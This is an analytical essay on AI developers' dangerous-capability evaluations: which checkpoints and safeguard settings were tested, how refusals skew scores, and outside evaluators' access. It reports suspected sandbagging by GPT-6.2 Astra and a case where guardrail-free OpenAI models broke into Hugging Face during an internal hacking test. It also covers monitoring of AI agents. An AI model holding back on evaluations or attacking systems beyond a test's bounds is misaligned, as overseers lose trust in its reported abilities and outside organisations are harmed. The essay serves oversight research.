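noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI measured the model's highest hacking scores without production safeguards, and that the version ordinary users get can't reproduce them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in exploiting 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. On ExploitGym, which covers a wider range of software, it scored 42.4%, against 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

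OpenAI trains the model to refuse requests and also runs classifiers around it, so Astra may still have refused some tasks with production safeguards off. *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (The Vanguard USA) quotes OpenAI's claim that a newer specialist model beats Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request", which implies that Astra does refuse some of them.

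Any refusals would have little effect on OpenAI's main conclusion that Astra reaches the Critical threshold for hacking, because they could only have made the model look less capable. They also can't have lowered a score of 100%. They matter more for the comparisons on ExploitGym, where noze lists Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 30.4% and Opus 5 at 22.0%. Those figures rank the models' abilities fairly only if all the models refused at similarly low rates.

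The ExploitBench score may also be too high because Astra can use published flaws from its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different published flaw to take control. OpenAI therefore built a version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. According to noze, Astra scored 39.0% on this version and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%.

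### GPT-6.2 and the outside testers

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) separates the evaluations that inform its threshold decisions from "additional informational assessments". Based on the section numbers in thezvi's commentary on the card, the outside biology tests, including SecureBio's, are in the informational group. This structure suggests that OpenAI uses the outside results as context and gives its own tests more weight in the threshold decisions.

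The outside results do not all agree with OpenAI's. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's High-level biology tests and slightly better on the Critical ones. Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found both gains and losses. thezvi suspects the model recognised the tests and held back.

The model may also have refused more often, since OpenAI had adjusted its refusal boundaries. Extra refusals could explain a fall in its unadjusted scores. But if OpenAI again counted refusals as correct answers, extra refusals would have raised the adjusted scores, so a fall in those would need a different explanation. Readers need to know which score fell before they can take the drop as a sign of sandbagging.

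The version tested also matters for the hardest hacking tests, because failures are evidence of a limit only if the model kept trying. Infobae reports that in an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems. One let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. But no model broke into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

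### Anthropic's default for Opus 5

Anthropic described the versions it tested for Claude 3 in 2024 as low-refusal. For Opus 4.6, it used several snapshots, including helpful-only ones. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic states that, unless it specifies otherwise, all evaluation results are "from the final snapshot of the model and include safeguards". A result without a note therefore presumably comes from a model that could refuse.

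Anthropic is less clear about which safeguards the default includes. In the hacking section, it says it disabled production safety interventions during testing, "as elsewhere in this card". It also left out real-time probes when it tested the model's responses to harmful requests. Both statements fit the default if "safeguards" there means only the model's refusal training, but Anthropic does not say whether it does.

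Anthropic also variously describes the helpful-only version as having no safeguards, having had its harmlessness safeguards removed, and having "reduced harmlessness training". A model with reduced harmlessness training might still refuse some requests, which could affect its score.

| Opus 5 test | Anthropic's description of the version | In common terms |
|---|---|---|
| Automated biology tests | Several snapshots and a "helpful-only" version, with the highest score reported | Helpful-only and ordinary versions combined |
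| 24-hour protein design project | "An early snapshot" | Unclear whether it could refuse |
| ExploitBench | "Production safety interventions are disabled" | Probably a safeguards-off configuration |
| OSS-Fuzz (finding and exploiting flaws in open-source software) | "All safeguards turned off" | Probably a safeguards-off configuration |
| Firefox, CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym | "Default security mitigations turned off" | Probably a safeguards-off configuration |
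| AISI's simulated network attacks | "Early checkpoints" | Safeguards not specified |
| AI research tasks | "An earlier snapshot" | Safeguards not specified |
| Influence campaigns | "Helpful-only" variant, then the fully trained model | Before and after refusal training |

### What supports Anthropic's biology claim

Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. It claims that Opus 5 has not reached the next level, CB-2, at which a model could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

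The automated tests give that claim little support. On the tests related to new weapons, Opus 5 did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic skipped expert red-teaming and trials with human participants because it judged that Opus 5 was no more capable than Mythos 5 overall. That judgement depended partly on the three runs of the protein design project, and the early snapshot of Opus 5 that failed there may have been less capable than the final model. The reported failure was not a refusal, but it is weak evidence for skipping the slower tests.

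Anthropic again reports only the highest score on each automated test, so readers can't tell whether it came from the helpful-only version. Comparisons with other companies are difficult too, because they can depend on how refusals are scored. OpenAI's virology troubleshooting test appears to be the same as VCT, since both companies cite an average expert score of about 22%. Opus 5 scored 59%, about 3 points above the unadjusted score for OpenAI's Astra but 4 points below the score that counts Astra's refusals as correct.

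### Whether refusals lowered Opus 5's hacking scores

Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but much worse at exploiting them. In 250 attempts to exploit flaws in Firefox, Opus 5 made at least partial progress 218 times and produced a full working exploit 131 times. The figures for Mythos 5 were 225 and 221. On OSS-Fuzz, the two models found flaws in about 80% of the targets, but Opus 5 completed 4 full exploits while Mythos 5 completed 13.

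A model that found flaws but sometimes refused to write exploits for them would produce the same pattern. Opus 5 has been trained to refuse harmful hacking requests. In a separate test without extra safeguards, it refused 89% of plainly malicious requests in Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic published no refusal rates alongside its hacking benchmarks, so the scores alone cannot rule out refusals as the explanation.

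Other evidence suggests that refusals were not the main cause. In the same coding tool, Opus 5 completed 99.82% of requests that were harmless or had both offensive and defensive uses. In half of its ExploitBench attempts, Anthropic automatically prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped early. This raised its average only from 9.62 to 10.14 of 16 steps, so stopping early probably didn't lower its score much. Anthropic's review of 200 transcripts from its hacking tests found no sandbagging that would have affected the results.

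AISI, however, found early checkpoints of Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 in simulated attacks on computer networks. Opus 5 completed an attack on a company network in 8 of 10 attempts. On a better-defended network, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, though Mythos 5 got further on average. These attacks rely on weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, so they may require less exploit-writing, which Opus 5 struggled with in Anthropic's tests. Running a helpful-only version on the Firefox test would show directly whether refusals contributed to the gap there.

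Refusals matter less to Anthropic's conclusions about its models' ability to do AI research. Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two of the automated tasks, so Anthropic no longer relies on that suite to rule out dangerous ability. It relies mainly on measures of the pace of its AI progress and on the experience of staff who use the model, who say it is not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers and engineers.

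### One test run on both versions

Anthropic's test of political influence campaigns is easier to interpret because the card gives results with and without refusal training. The model had to run a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media, where it dealt with account bans, posting limits and changes to its instructions. In one scenario it had to discourage people from voting for a candidate, and in the other it had to inflame social divisions.

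The helpful-only version of Opus 5 had a median score of 23.5 out of 32 for the first scenario and 26 for the second, from eight attempts at the hardest setting. Mythos 5's helpful-only version scored 24 and 23.5. The fully trained versions refused to take part.

Anthropic says the helpful-only model was "well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation" and would need substantial human direction for many steps. But it does not say what score would indicate that capability. A score of 26 out of 32 does not look far below the top of the scale, so readers have to trust Anthropic's judgement about how the simulation differs from a real campaign.

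### When approved users get a less restricted model

Anthropic offers one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 is available to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions and is not available in Anthropic's consumer app. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic mostly compares Opus 5 with Mythos 5 on hacking ability and with Fable 5 on how much the safeguards block.

Opus 5 also has different levels of access. By default, its classifiers let users look for flaws in source code but block the same work on compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. Approved security researchers can have blocks removed for work such as finding and verifying flaws. Companies can apply to use it for penetration testing, which means attacking their own systems to find weaknesses.

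OpenAI calls its version of this arrangement Daybreak. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version of Astra does defensive work such as reviewing code but blocks requests to create exploits. Daybreak members get wider access. The Vanguard USA describes Daybreak Blue as the tier for defenders and Daybreak Red as the tier offering advanced or non-public models for simulated attacks. At launch, OpenAI planned to offer GPT-6.2 Astra with reduced cyber refusals only to customers it had separately approved for Red. Even these customers face monitoring and restrictions on the most dangerous assistance.

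A claim that a product lacks a dangerous ability therefore has to cover the least restricted version that any customer can use. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly calls for a new assessment when a significant change in access means the old one no longer reasonably applies. Testing only the default version could miss abilities available to thousands of approved users. It could also count tasks that safeguards interrupted as tasks the model failed. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may mistakenly slow or stop legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to security.

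A helpful-only test of the general model may not be enough either. In November 2026, OpenAI began offering Daybreak Red customers a specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber. The Vanguard USA reports that the model found at least 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra even when Astra complies. If so, Astra's score understates what those customers can do. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for GPT-6 Cyber, where customers and outside reviewers can look for claims about its abilities.

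### Comparing the disclosures

The Google and Meta examples discussed so far, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3, date from 2024 and don't show how those companies test their current models. The refusal results for the Chinese models DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 come from outside testers.

The table compares what OpenAI, Anthropic and SecureBio have disclosed about three recent models. Anthropic has released models since Opus 5, including Fable 5.2, and its default for those may differ.

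| Developer and model | Tests | Version tested | Refusals reported? | Result with refusals or safeguards in place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | High-level biology | Model trained to refuse | Yes, through adjusted scores | Yes, the unadjusted scores |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Critical-level biology | Ordinary model, with a helpful-only version on most tests | No rate for the helpful-only version | Yes, for the ordinary model |
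| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | ExploitBench and ExploitGym | Production safeguards off | No rate with the ExploitBench score | Separate tests of resistance to jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio's biology tests | Several variants, including one without biological safeguards | Yes, by SecureBio | Yes, the safeguarded variants refused |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Automated biology | Several snapshots and a helpful-only version | No rate | Not separately |
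| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Hacking benchmarks | Final model with production safeguards off | No rate | Separate tests of blocking and jailbreaks |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Influence campaigns | Helpful-only and fully trained versions | No rate for the helpful-only version | Yes, the fully trained model refused |

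## Disputes over which checkpoint was tested

A developer that accurately reports which safeguards it switched off for a test can still mislead readers if it tested an earlier version of the model. The best-documented disputes about this involve OpenAI. Critics have complained that it tested models too early in training, left refusals in place, and did not say which version it had tested.

### How the tested and released models come apart

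Developers usually keep training a model while evaluators test it, because some tests take weeks. Suppose a developer plans to release a model at the end of week ten. In week four it saves an early checkpoint and gives it to outside testers and to the staff running trials with novices. In week five it copies the current checkpoint and trains the copy, called the helpful-only branch, to comply with every request. The main model keeps learning to code, use tools and refuse, but the branch gets none of that training. In week nine the developer picks a release candidate, which leaves a week to test it. After the release, the developer may still change the weights or the system prompt.

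The trial with novices therefore used a model that had five weeks' less training than the release candidate. The helpful-only branch is four weeks behind and has also had training that the released model never gets. OpenAI (2025) says in the system card for its small reasoning model o3-mini that its pre-mitigation models go through different post-training from the models it launches. Such a branch could score low because it is older or because it lost some ability when the developer removed its refusals.

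The gap between testing and release can be short. OpenAI put a near-final o3-mini on a public jailbreaking site on 4 January 2025 and launched the model on 31 January. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), SecureBio finished testing two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 on 9 April 2026, two weeks before the date on the card. But the number of weeks is a poor guide to how much the model improved, which depends on what the developer trained it to do in that time.

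Models also change after release. When OpenAI compares a new model with older ones, it uses the older models' latest versions and warns that their scores may differ slightly from those published at launch. Readers can't tell from this warning how many times an older model has been updated, or whether any update led to new tests for dangerous capabilities.

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asks developers to test earlier and forecast capabilities better. It prefers this to adding more tests just before release, because a powerful model can endanger the public while only the company's own staff are using it. Testing an early checkpoint becomes a problem when a developer presents the result as a description of the model it released.

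### The o1 system card

When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in December 2024, readers of the system card noticed that o1 often scored lower than o1-preview, which was already available. The analyst Dylan Patel asked what OpenAI had done to make the model worse. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company had run the dangerous-capability tests on an earlier checkpoint that did not follow instructions as well, and that the released model was better. The blogger Zvi collected these exchanges in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* and argued that OpenAI had not published a proper card for o1.

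When asked why OpenAI had not used the current version and revised the card, Roon said that progress was so rapid that the company had to write more of these cards. Roon added that OpenAI intends these tests more to certify that a model isn't dangerous than to show off what it can do. That purpose is a reason to be more careful about which version is tested, because a company that understates its model's ability in a danger test may give the model weaker safeguards than it needs, while understating it in an advertisement harms only the company's own sales.

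How much the older checkpoint mattered depends on how close o1 was to a threshold. OpenAI rated it medium risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low risk for hacking and autonomy. Under the then-current framework, only a rating of high or above would have blocked its release. Zvi would not have been surprised if o1 deserved a medium rating in more categories, but would have been surprised by a high one. On that estimate, testing the older checkpoint probably didn't change the decision to release o1, though testing an older checkpoint could change the decision for a model closer to the threshold.

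Zvi's title also claims more than the evidence establishes. Roon's posts were about the dangerous-capability tests, including a machine learning benchmark, but Zvi assumes, perhaps correctly, that the refusal and jailbreak results came from an older checkpoint too. Zvi asked OpenAI which results described the released model, but had received no substantive answer about two days later.

Testing the right checkpoint would not have been enough to find out what o1 could do. METR tested o1 as an agent, working through tasks with tools, and estimated that around 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including some where o1 failed to use its tools correctly. Zvi presumes that METR had the final version. If so, poor elicitation may have hidden at least as much of o1's ability as the older checkpoint did.

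OpenAI was clearer in the o3-mini card the following month, where it named two versions, "o3-mini-near-final-checkpoint" and the launched o3-mini, and listed which tests it had run on each. It used the near-final version only for outside red-teaming and two persuasion studies with human participants, which are slow to repeat. OpenAI says the launched model has the same base model with small post-training improvements, and that conclusions from the earlier tests still hold. The shared base model is weak evidence for this, because reinforcement learning after pretraining can add a lot of ability to a reasoning model. Scores from both versions on the same test would have been better evidence.

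### The o3 complaints

In April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut its safety testing from months to days. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relayed the report on 11 April. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers had only days to evaluate o3.

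Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* quotes a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, who called it "bad practice" to release a different model from the one the company had evaluated. According to The Decoder, OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. OpenAI attributed its shorter testing schedule to automated testing, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

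Both sides could be right about the facts, because a checkpoint can be nearly identical to the final model in most respects and still differ on the skill being tested. Four months earlier, Roon had blamed a checkpoint for o1 scores that were lower than an older model's. His explanation is hard to reconcile with a general claim that checkpoints and final models barely differ, but it doesn't show how close the o3 versions were. Outsiders could not check this because they would have needed access to both versions.

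A developer that runs a week of automated tests after training ends is testing the right model, but a week is too short for trials with novices or for training a special version of the model for biology or hacking. Six months of testing while the model is still changing is more thorough, but the model tested is not the one the public will use.

### The promise to test fine-tuned versions

In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it would test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", such as biological weapons, without any safeguards. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, praises the commitment in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* and says no other company had made one as strong. But he could not tell from OpenAI's public reports whether it was keeping its commitment.

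*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says more bluntly that OpenAI ignored the part of its promise about fine-tuning, though the record is a little more mixed. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI lists "custom model training" among the methods it used to bring out abilities "where relevant", but it doesn't say in that passage which tests involved it. The Decoder found only one specific result in the card, for the older GPT-4o, which could solve a particular biology task after fine-tuning. OpenAI told the Financial Times that there was no standard requirement for processes such as fine-tuning, and that it followed best practices and documented them openly. But the complaint was about OpenAI's own promise, which did not depend on an industry standard.

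Days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published the second version of its framework. Fortune (2025) reports that some safety experts welcomed the framework's clearer risk categories, while Adler criticised OpenAI for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models and accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

OpenAI ran such tests on its open-weight model gpt-oss that summer, after METR and other outside reviewers had made recommendations. METR (2025) says OpenAI adopted 9 of its 17 recommendations and at least partially addressed all six that METR considered highly urgent. One of these asked for extra checks on the lab protocol test, where the model had stayed below the expert baseline. This shows that OpenAI can do this kind of testing and let outsiders review the method, but not whether it did the same for closed models such as o1 and o3.

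People who agree with Adler about fine-tuning still disagree about how much it can prove. Under his post, one commenter recalls arguing in 2022 that dangerous-capability tests would be "worse than useless" unless they eventually included fine-tuning. Another points out that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at release, because users keep building better tools around it. Adler accepts this, but replies that companies sometimes already have a specialised version in-house and don't seem to test that either.

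### Cases from 2026

The GPT-5.5 card is more specific about outside testing than the o1 card. OpenAI gave CAISI and AISI a "representative launch checkpoint" and a second checkpoint with reduced refusals. When CAISI's experts ran into refusals on hacking tasks, they switched to the second checkpoint. Providing both helps because the first is close to what the public gets, while the second can show what the model does when it complies.

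SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints with the outer biology filters off, but a high refusal rate limited what it could learn from one of its task-based tests. OpenAI says that these checkpoints "differ slightly" from the deployed model, and that SecureBio plans to repeat its tests on the deployed version and report any differences as needed. Until it does, readers can't tell whether the difference matters for biology. If the deployed model refuses as often, much of the uncertainty will remain even after the tests are repeated.

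In a different case, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 with a system card only for GPT-5.4 Thinking, as Mahajan and a co-author (2026) pointed out in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art). They had started looking into it after accidentally spending $6,000 running biology questions on GPT-5.2 Pro, which also had no system card, instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. The Pro model did much better than they expected.

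They later corrected the post, because Pro is probably not a separate model. OpenAI describes GPT-5 Pro as the ordinary reasoning model with a setting that uses more parallel computing power to answer. A commenter on the post suggests that OpenAI considers its tests of the underlying model sufficient because they should show that the model is safe whatever software someone builds around it. This is reasonable if the tests leave a wide margin below the danger threshold. When GPT-5 was close to the High threshold for biology, OpenAI tested the Pro setting separately.

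A model's score can cross an expert baseline when the setting changes, as it did with GPT-5.5. On the test of tacit laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80% when OpenAI did not count refusals as correct, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored just above it, at 81.67%. The difference did not affect GPT-5.5's classification, because OpenAI was already treating it as High for biology. For a model that OpenAI wanted to keep below High, testing only the ordinary setting could have given the wrong answer even on the right checkpoint.

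Sometimes a developer publishes no report to dispute. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without the usual report. The security company SplxAI then tested the public model and found it three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse. Outsiders who test after release have the right checkpoint, but its safeguards are on, so SplxAI's result does not measure the model's underlying ability.

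### Three complaints that need different answers

Critics often treat these problems as one, and an answer to one can sound like an answer to all of them. For example, when OpenAI says that its checkpoints are nearly identical to its final models, it answers a complaint about timing, but if both versions refuse biology questions, neither score measures ability. Conversely, a helpful-only test from week five can't detect a dangerous skill that the model learned in week eight.

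| Complaint | Example | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tested the model at the wrong point in training | OpenAI ran o1's dangerous-capability tests on a weaker checkpoint | Evidence that the release candidate is no better at the relevant tasks |
| The tested version had the wrong safeguards | SecureBio's GPT-5.5 checkpoints often refused one of its tests | Results from a helpful-only version, or refusal rates low enough not to matter |
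| The developer did not identify the version | Readers took the scores in the o1 card to describe the released o1 | A named checkpoint and configuration for every result |

The other two complaints are harder to resolve when a developer doesn't identify the checkpoint it tested. If OpenAI had stated in the o1 card that the scores came from an earlier checkpoint, readers could have argued about whether that checkpoint was close enough. Instead, they learned this from an employee's social media posts. The argument about GPT-5.4 Pro also began with uncertainty about what the product was and whether the existing card covered it.

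### Testing several checkpoints

One remedy is to test checkpoints throughout training and report the highest score, as Anthropic does for automated biology tests. The highest score shows that at least one version could do that well, so the developer can't lower its risk estimate by choosing a weak checkpoint. Chance also slightly inflates the highest of several scores, which makes the risk estimate more cautious.

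The method can't show how ability changed after the last test. If three checkpoints score 30%, 36% and 41%, the release candidate may well score above 41% because the scores were still rising. If they score 38%, 41% and 40%, there is less reason to expect a late jump. Developers should therefore publish every checkpoint's score, not only the highest. They should also state which checkpoints were helpful-only, since it is hard to tell whether ability is still growing from a late checkpoint that refuses half the questions.

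### Rerunning part of the test

A developer without time to repeat every test can rerun some of the questions on the release candidate. How well this works depends on which questions the developer picks and whether the model tries to answer them.

In an invented example, an early helpful-only checkpoint answers 160 of 400 biology questions correctly, or 40%, and the danger threshold is 50%. Five weeks later, the developer makes a new helpful-only version from the release candidate and gives it 100 of the questions, chosen at random. The early checkpoint got 40 of these right. The developer might see any of these results:

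| What changed in five weeks | Score on all 400 questions if the model tries them | Score on the 100-question rerun |
|---|---|---|
| The model improved in every subject | 55% | 55% |
| The model improved only at troubleshooting failed experiments | 46% | 46% |
| The model improved in every subject, but the developer reran the questions on a version that refuses 27% of them | 55% | 40% |

The rerun detects the broad improvement. Suppose the new version got 20 of the 100 questions right that the old one got wrong, and the old one got 5 right that the new one got wrong. The gain is 15 points with a margin of error of about 9, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The rerun can't establish whether the new version is above the threshold, because a score of 55% on 100 questions is compatible with a true score from about 45% to 65%. But the gain gives the developer a clear reason to run all 400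 questions.

Retesting the new version on a random sample of questions can miss an improvement in troubleshooting. Suppose 40 of the 400 questions are about troubleshooting, and the model went from 8 correct answers to 32 while its other scores stayed the same. A random sample of 100 would include only about ten of these questions. If only the new version was right on 10 questions in the sample and only the old one on 4, the gain is 6 points with a margin of error of about 7, and the developer may report no significant change. Yet the model has gone from 20% to 80% on what may be the main skill a novice lacks to make a working pathogen. Rerunning just the 40 troubleshooting questions would have taken less work and made the jump obvious.

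Even the broad improvement does not appear in the refusing version's score. That version attempts 73% of the questions and, if the refusals are spread evenly, answers 55% of those correctly, for a total of 40%, the same as the early checkpoint. A developer who tests the helpful-only branch early and the ordinary release candidate late could easily conclude, wrongly, that nothing had changed. To avoid this mistake, the developer needs either a new helpful-only branch, which requires another training run, or a count of refusals on the rerun.

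### Limits that trigger new tests

A developer can also decide in advance how much further training it will allow before it has to repeat the tests, measured in training steps, computing power or weeks. Keeping to this limit caps the amount of training between the tested and released models, but the developer still has to show that this much training can't add a dangerous ability. A modest amount might fix the way a model follows instructions or uses tools, and so let it use skills it already had.

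A limit on scores avoids some of this difficulty, because it depends on what the training achieved. OpenAI already uses such a limit to compare successive models, and decided beforehand that it would investigate further if scores on a set of biochemistry tests rose by 30%. GPT-5.5 scored 32.32%, against 30.97% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and OpenAI called the difference of 1.35% well within the limit.

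This limit is loose. OpenAI seems to count the 30% in percentage points, so GPT-5.5 would have needed about 61%, nearly double its predecessor's score, to trigger an investigation. If OpenAI counted it as a proportion of the old score, about 40% would be enough. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26%, far below the first figure but just under the second. A developer that adopts such a rule for checkpoints should say how it counts the increase, and should set the limit low enough that several smaller increases could not add up to push a model past a danger threshold unnoticed.

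*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* proposes a safety buffer instead. The developer estimates how much better the model might do with more effort to bring out its abilities, and adds that to the score. According to the post, this is better than rushing to finish every test before release if a company isn't going to delay the release for testing. The same buffer could allow for gains from late training. With a 10-point buffer, the early checkpoint in the invented example would already have counted as reaching the 50% threshold, and the developer would have strengthened its safeguards without needing to detect any later gain. But a buffer based on a low estimate can be too small. If the early checkpoint had scored 38%, a 10-point buffer would have left it below the threshold, even though the 15-point improvement would have taken the model past it.

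### Naming the version

The easiest remedy is for developers to publish an identifier for the model version behind each result. For a helpful-only branch, they should also give the checkpoint it came from and the date it split off, and for the released model, the date of any later update. Readers could then see which results come from the released model and which rely on the developer's judgement that an earlier version was similar enough, though an identifier is not evidence of what a model can do.

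Readers still have to trust that the developer named the tested model correctly. To support the name, the developer could include a cryptographic hash in the system card. This is a short code computed from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. An auditor with access to the stored models could then check whether the hash matches the copy that was tested and the copy now serving customers.

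## Who may run a version without safeguards, and under what containment

An auditor who could compare stored copies of a model would have far more access than most outside evaluators have had. Bowen and colleagues reviewed the field in March 2025 and found that independent evaluators mostly tested released models through the developer's interface, with safeguards on. They thought this might be because evaluators had little access to versions from before safeguards were added. Developers have since given some evaluators versions with fewer safeguards. In July 2026, it emerged that models in such tests had attacked real organisations, and access now comes with stricter conditions.

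### What a tester can learn from the public interface

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a model's successes on dangerous tasks as a lower bound on its capabilities. Testers can use a model's score on a sample of tasks to predict its score on others from the same set, but the skill may not carry over to a different setting.

A success through the public interface shows that the model has the capability and that the safeguards let the request through. A failure is weak evidence of inability, because the safeguards or the tester's poor prompts may have caused it. For example, SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model kept refusing.

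When a model refuses every dangerous request, a developer or regulator can't determine through the public interface whether the underlying model is dangerous, and so can't tell which release policy to follow. If the underlying model is harmless, Bowen and colleagues think the developer could probably publish its weights safely. If it is dangerous, they think the developer should keep the weights private, protect them from theft, and offer fine-tuning only once its safeguards are highly reliable.

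### What developers now provide

OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints of GPT-5 and some of its own test results, according to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Organisations working on hacking and biology tested the model with and without safety mitigations. Several other organisations could read the model's written reasoning directly, because some signs of sandbagging may appear only there.

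For both GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI invited a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model. The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI gives outsiders models that are public or ready for release unless a test needs a helpful-only version.

Shepparton News reports that AISI gets its access through voluntary agreements with the major developers. AISI describes itself as a trusted testing partner that can switch off developers' cyber classifiers.

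| Evaluator | Model | Version provided |
|---|---|---|
| METR | GPT-5 | Early checkpoint |
| AISI and CAISI | GPT-5.5 | A launch checkpoint and one with reduced refusals |
| SecureBio | GPT-6 Astra | Several, including a helpful-only checkpoint |
| SecureBio | GPT-6.2 Astra | Several, including one with no biological safeguards |
| Irregular | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an Anthropic research model | Classifiers off, safety training still in place |
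| AISI | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber classifiers off |

SecureBio has had access to the versions best suited to checking a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Evaluators who test hacking have more often had configurations with safeguards turned off. Those models can still refuse, so the evaluators still need to count refusals.

Some evaluators now also work inside the companies. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI has since signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with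 four firms*. These evaluators can get checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what they are studying.

This is much deeper access than a public interface gives, but the four organisations will mainly study alignment and monitoring. Apollo, for instance, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, which could help outsiders judge whether a model is likely to sandbag. ITPro doesn't mention any plan for the four to test whether a helpful-only model can build weapons or break into systems, which outsiders would need to do to check a claim that the model can't.

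### For and against wider access

Bowen and colleagues call the lack of independent tests on pre-mitigation models a critical weakness. They want developers to disclose these models' capabilities to approved government bodies, even when the details are too sensitive to publish. AISI adds that state evaluators have national security expertise that others lack. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that "we can't trust [developers] completely" to report on the safety of their own models (Gioino, 2026).

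OpenAI says that outside tests protect against self-confirmation. This is especially important when a developer claims that a model can't do something, because the developer chooses which version to test, which prompts to use and when to stop trying. An outsider who only reads the results can't tell whether a better attempt would have succeeded.

The case against wider access is mostly about security. The Straits Times reports that AI companies worry evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* warns that a malicious insider could misuse a helpful-only model, or that an intruder could reach it. Bowen and colleagues, who want more tests, also warn that pre-mitigation weights are a prime target for thieves, particularly at organisations that keep several versions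 of a model.

Barring outside evaluators would remove only part of the risk that a helpful-only model is stolen or misused, since the developer still needs one for its own tests. Evaluators also don't need a copy of the weights. If the developer hosts the model, it can log every request and cut off access. A dishonest employee at the evaluator could still misuse the model's answers but couldn't simply copy the model.

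Outside evaluators who get access may not be free to publish their results. OpenAI requires them to sign non-disclosure agreements and reviews their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. In a contract excerpt that OpenAI published in 2025, confidential information includes the outputs of any model version that is not public when the evaluator wants to publish. A helpful-only version normally never becomes public, so under those terms an evaluator would need written approval to report its outputs. Under another excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

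METR and Redwood agreed to similar limits. OpenAI received their full 61-page report, but the two groups published only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they couldn't independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI offers to pay its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result. Even so, if an evaluator found that a helpful-only model could do something OpenAI had said it couldn't, OpenAI could influence whether the evaluator published that finding.

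### OpenAI's models reach Hugging Face

Transformer describes the models that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal hacking test as "guardrail-free" versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. Gioino reports that OpenAI said it had intentionally not enabled its safeguards. Neither description makes clear whether the models were helpful-only or still had refusal training.

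Afterwards, OpenAI paused any work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It strengthened isolation, restricted networks and reduced standing privileges. In August, many workloads for its Astra models were still on hold pending a safer environment.

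OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. It expects them to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that an alert about a serious violation is false. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

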